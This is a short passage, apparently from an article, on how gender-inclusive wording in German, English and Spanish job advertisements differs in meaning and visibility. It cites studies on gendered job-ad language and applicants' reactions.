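These results don't transfer directly to words like "competitive" and "supportive". "Entwickler" and "Entwickler:in" describe the same job, so the German experiment could change only the gender of the title. English has no second form of "competitive" that keeps the meaning and drops the association with men, so an editor has to delete or replace the word, which can change what the employer is asking for.

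Readers are also much more likely to notice the German change than a change to English wording. The colon is recent and controversial, so applicants can recognise it as a deliberate choice. Someone reading an English advertisement cannot tell that an editor removed the word "competitive", so the removal is a poor signal. Castilla and Rho's near-zero results for English wording may therefore have a different cause from the zero average in the Spanish experiment.

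The closest English equivalent of the generic masculine is "he" for an unknown employee. In *The impact of gender-exclusive language on women's anticipated ostracism*, Stout and Dasgupta found that women considered job descriptions with only masculine words sexist and felt less motivated to pursue the job. For a model, avoiding "he" and "salesman" in English is a similar problem to writing "Entwickler:in" in German.

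An advertisement can also have gender-neutral grammar and still contain stereotypes. The Spanish rules change "si eres dinámico e innovador" (if you are dynamic and innovative) to "si eres una persona dinámica e innovadora", which addresses women as well as men but still describes the same personality. A Spanish or German employer who worries about both grammar and stereotypes needs to check for each separately.
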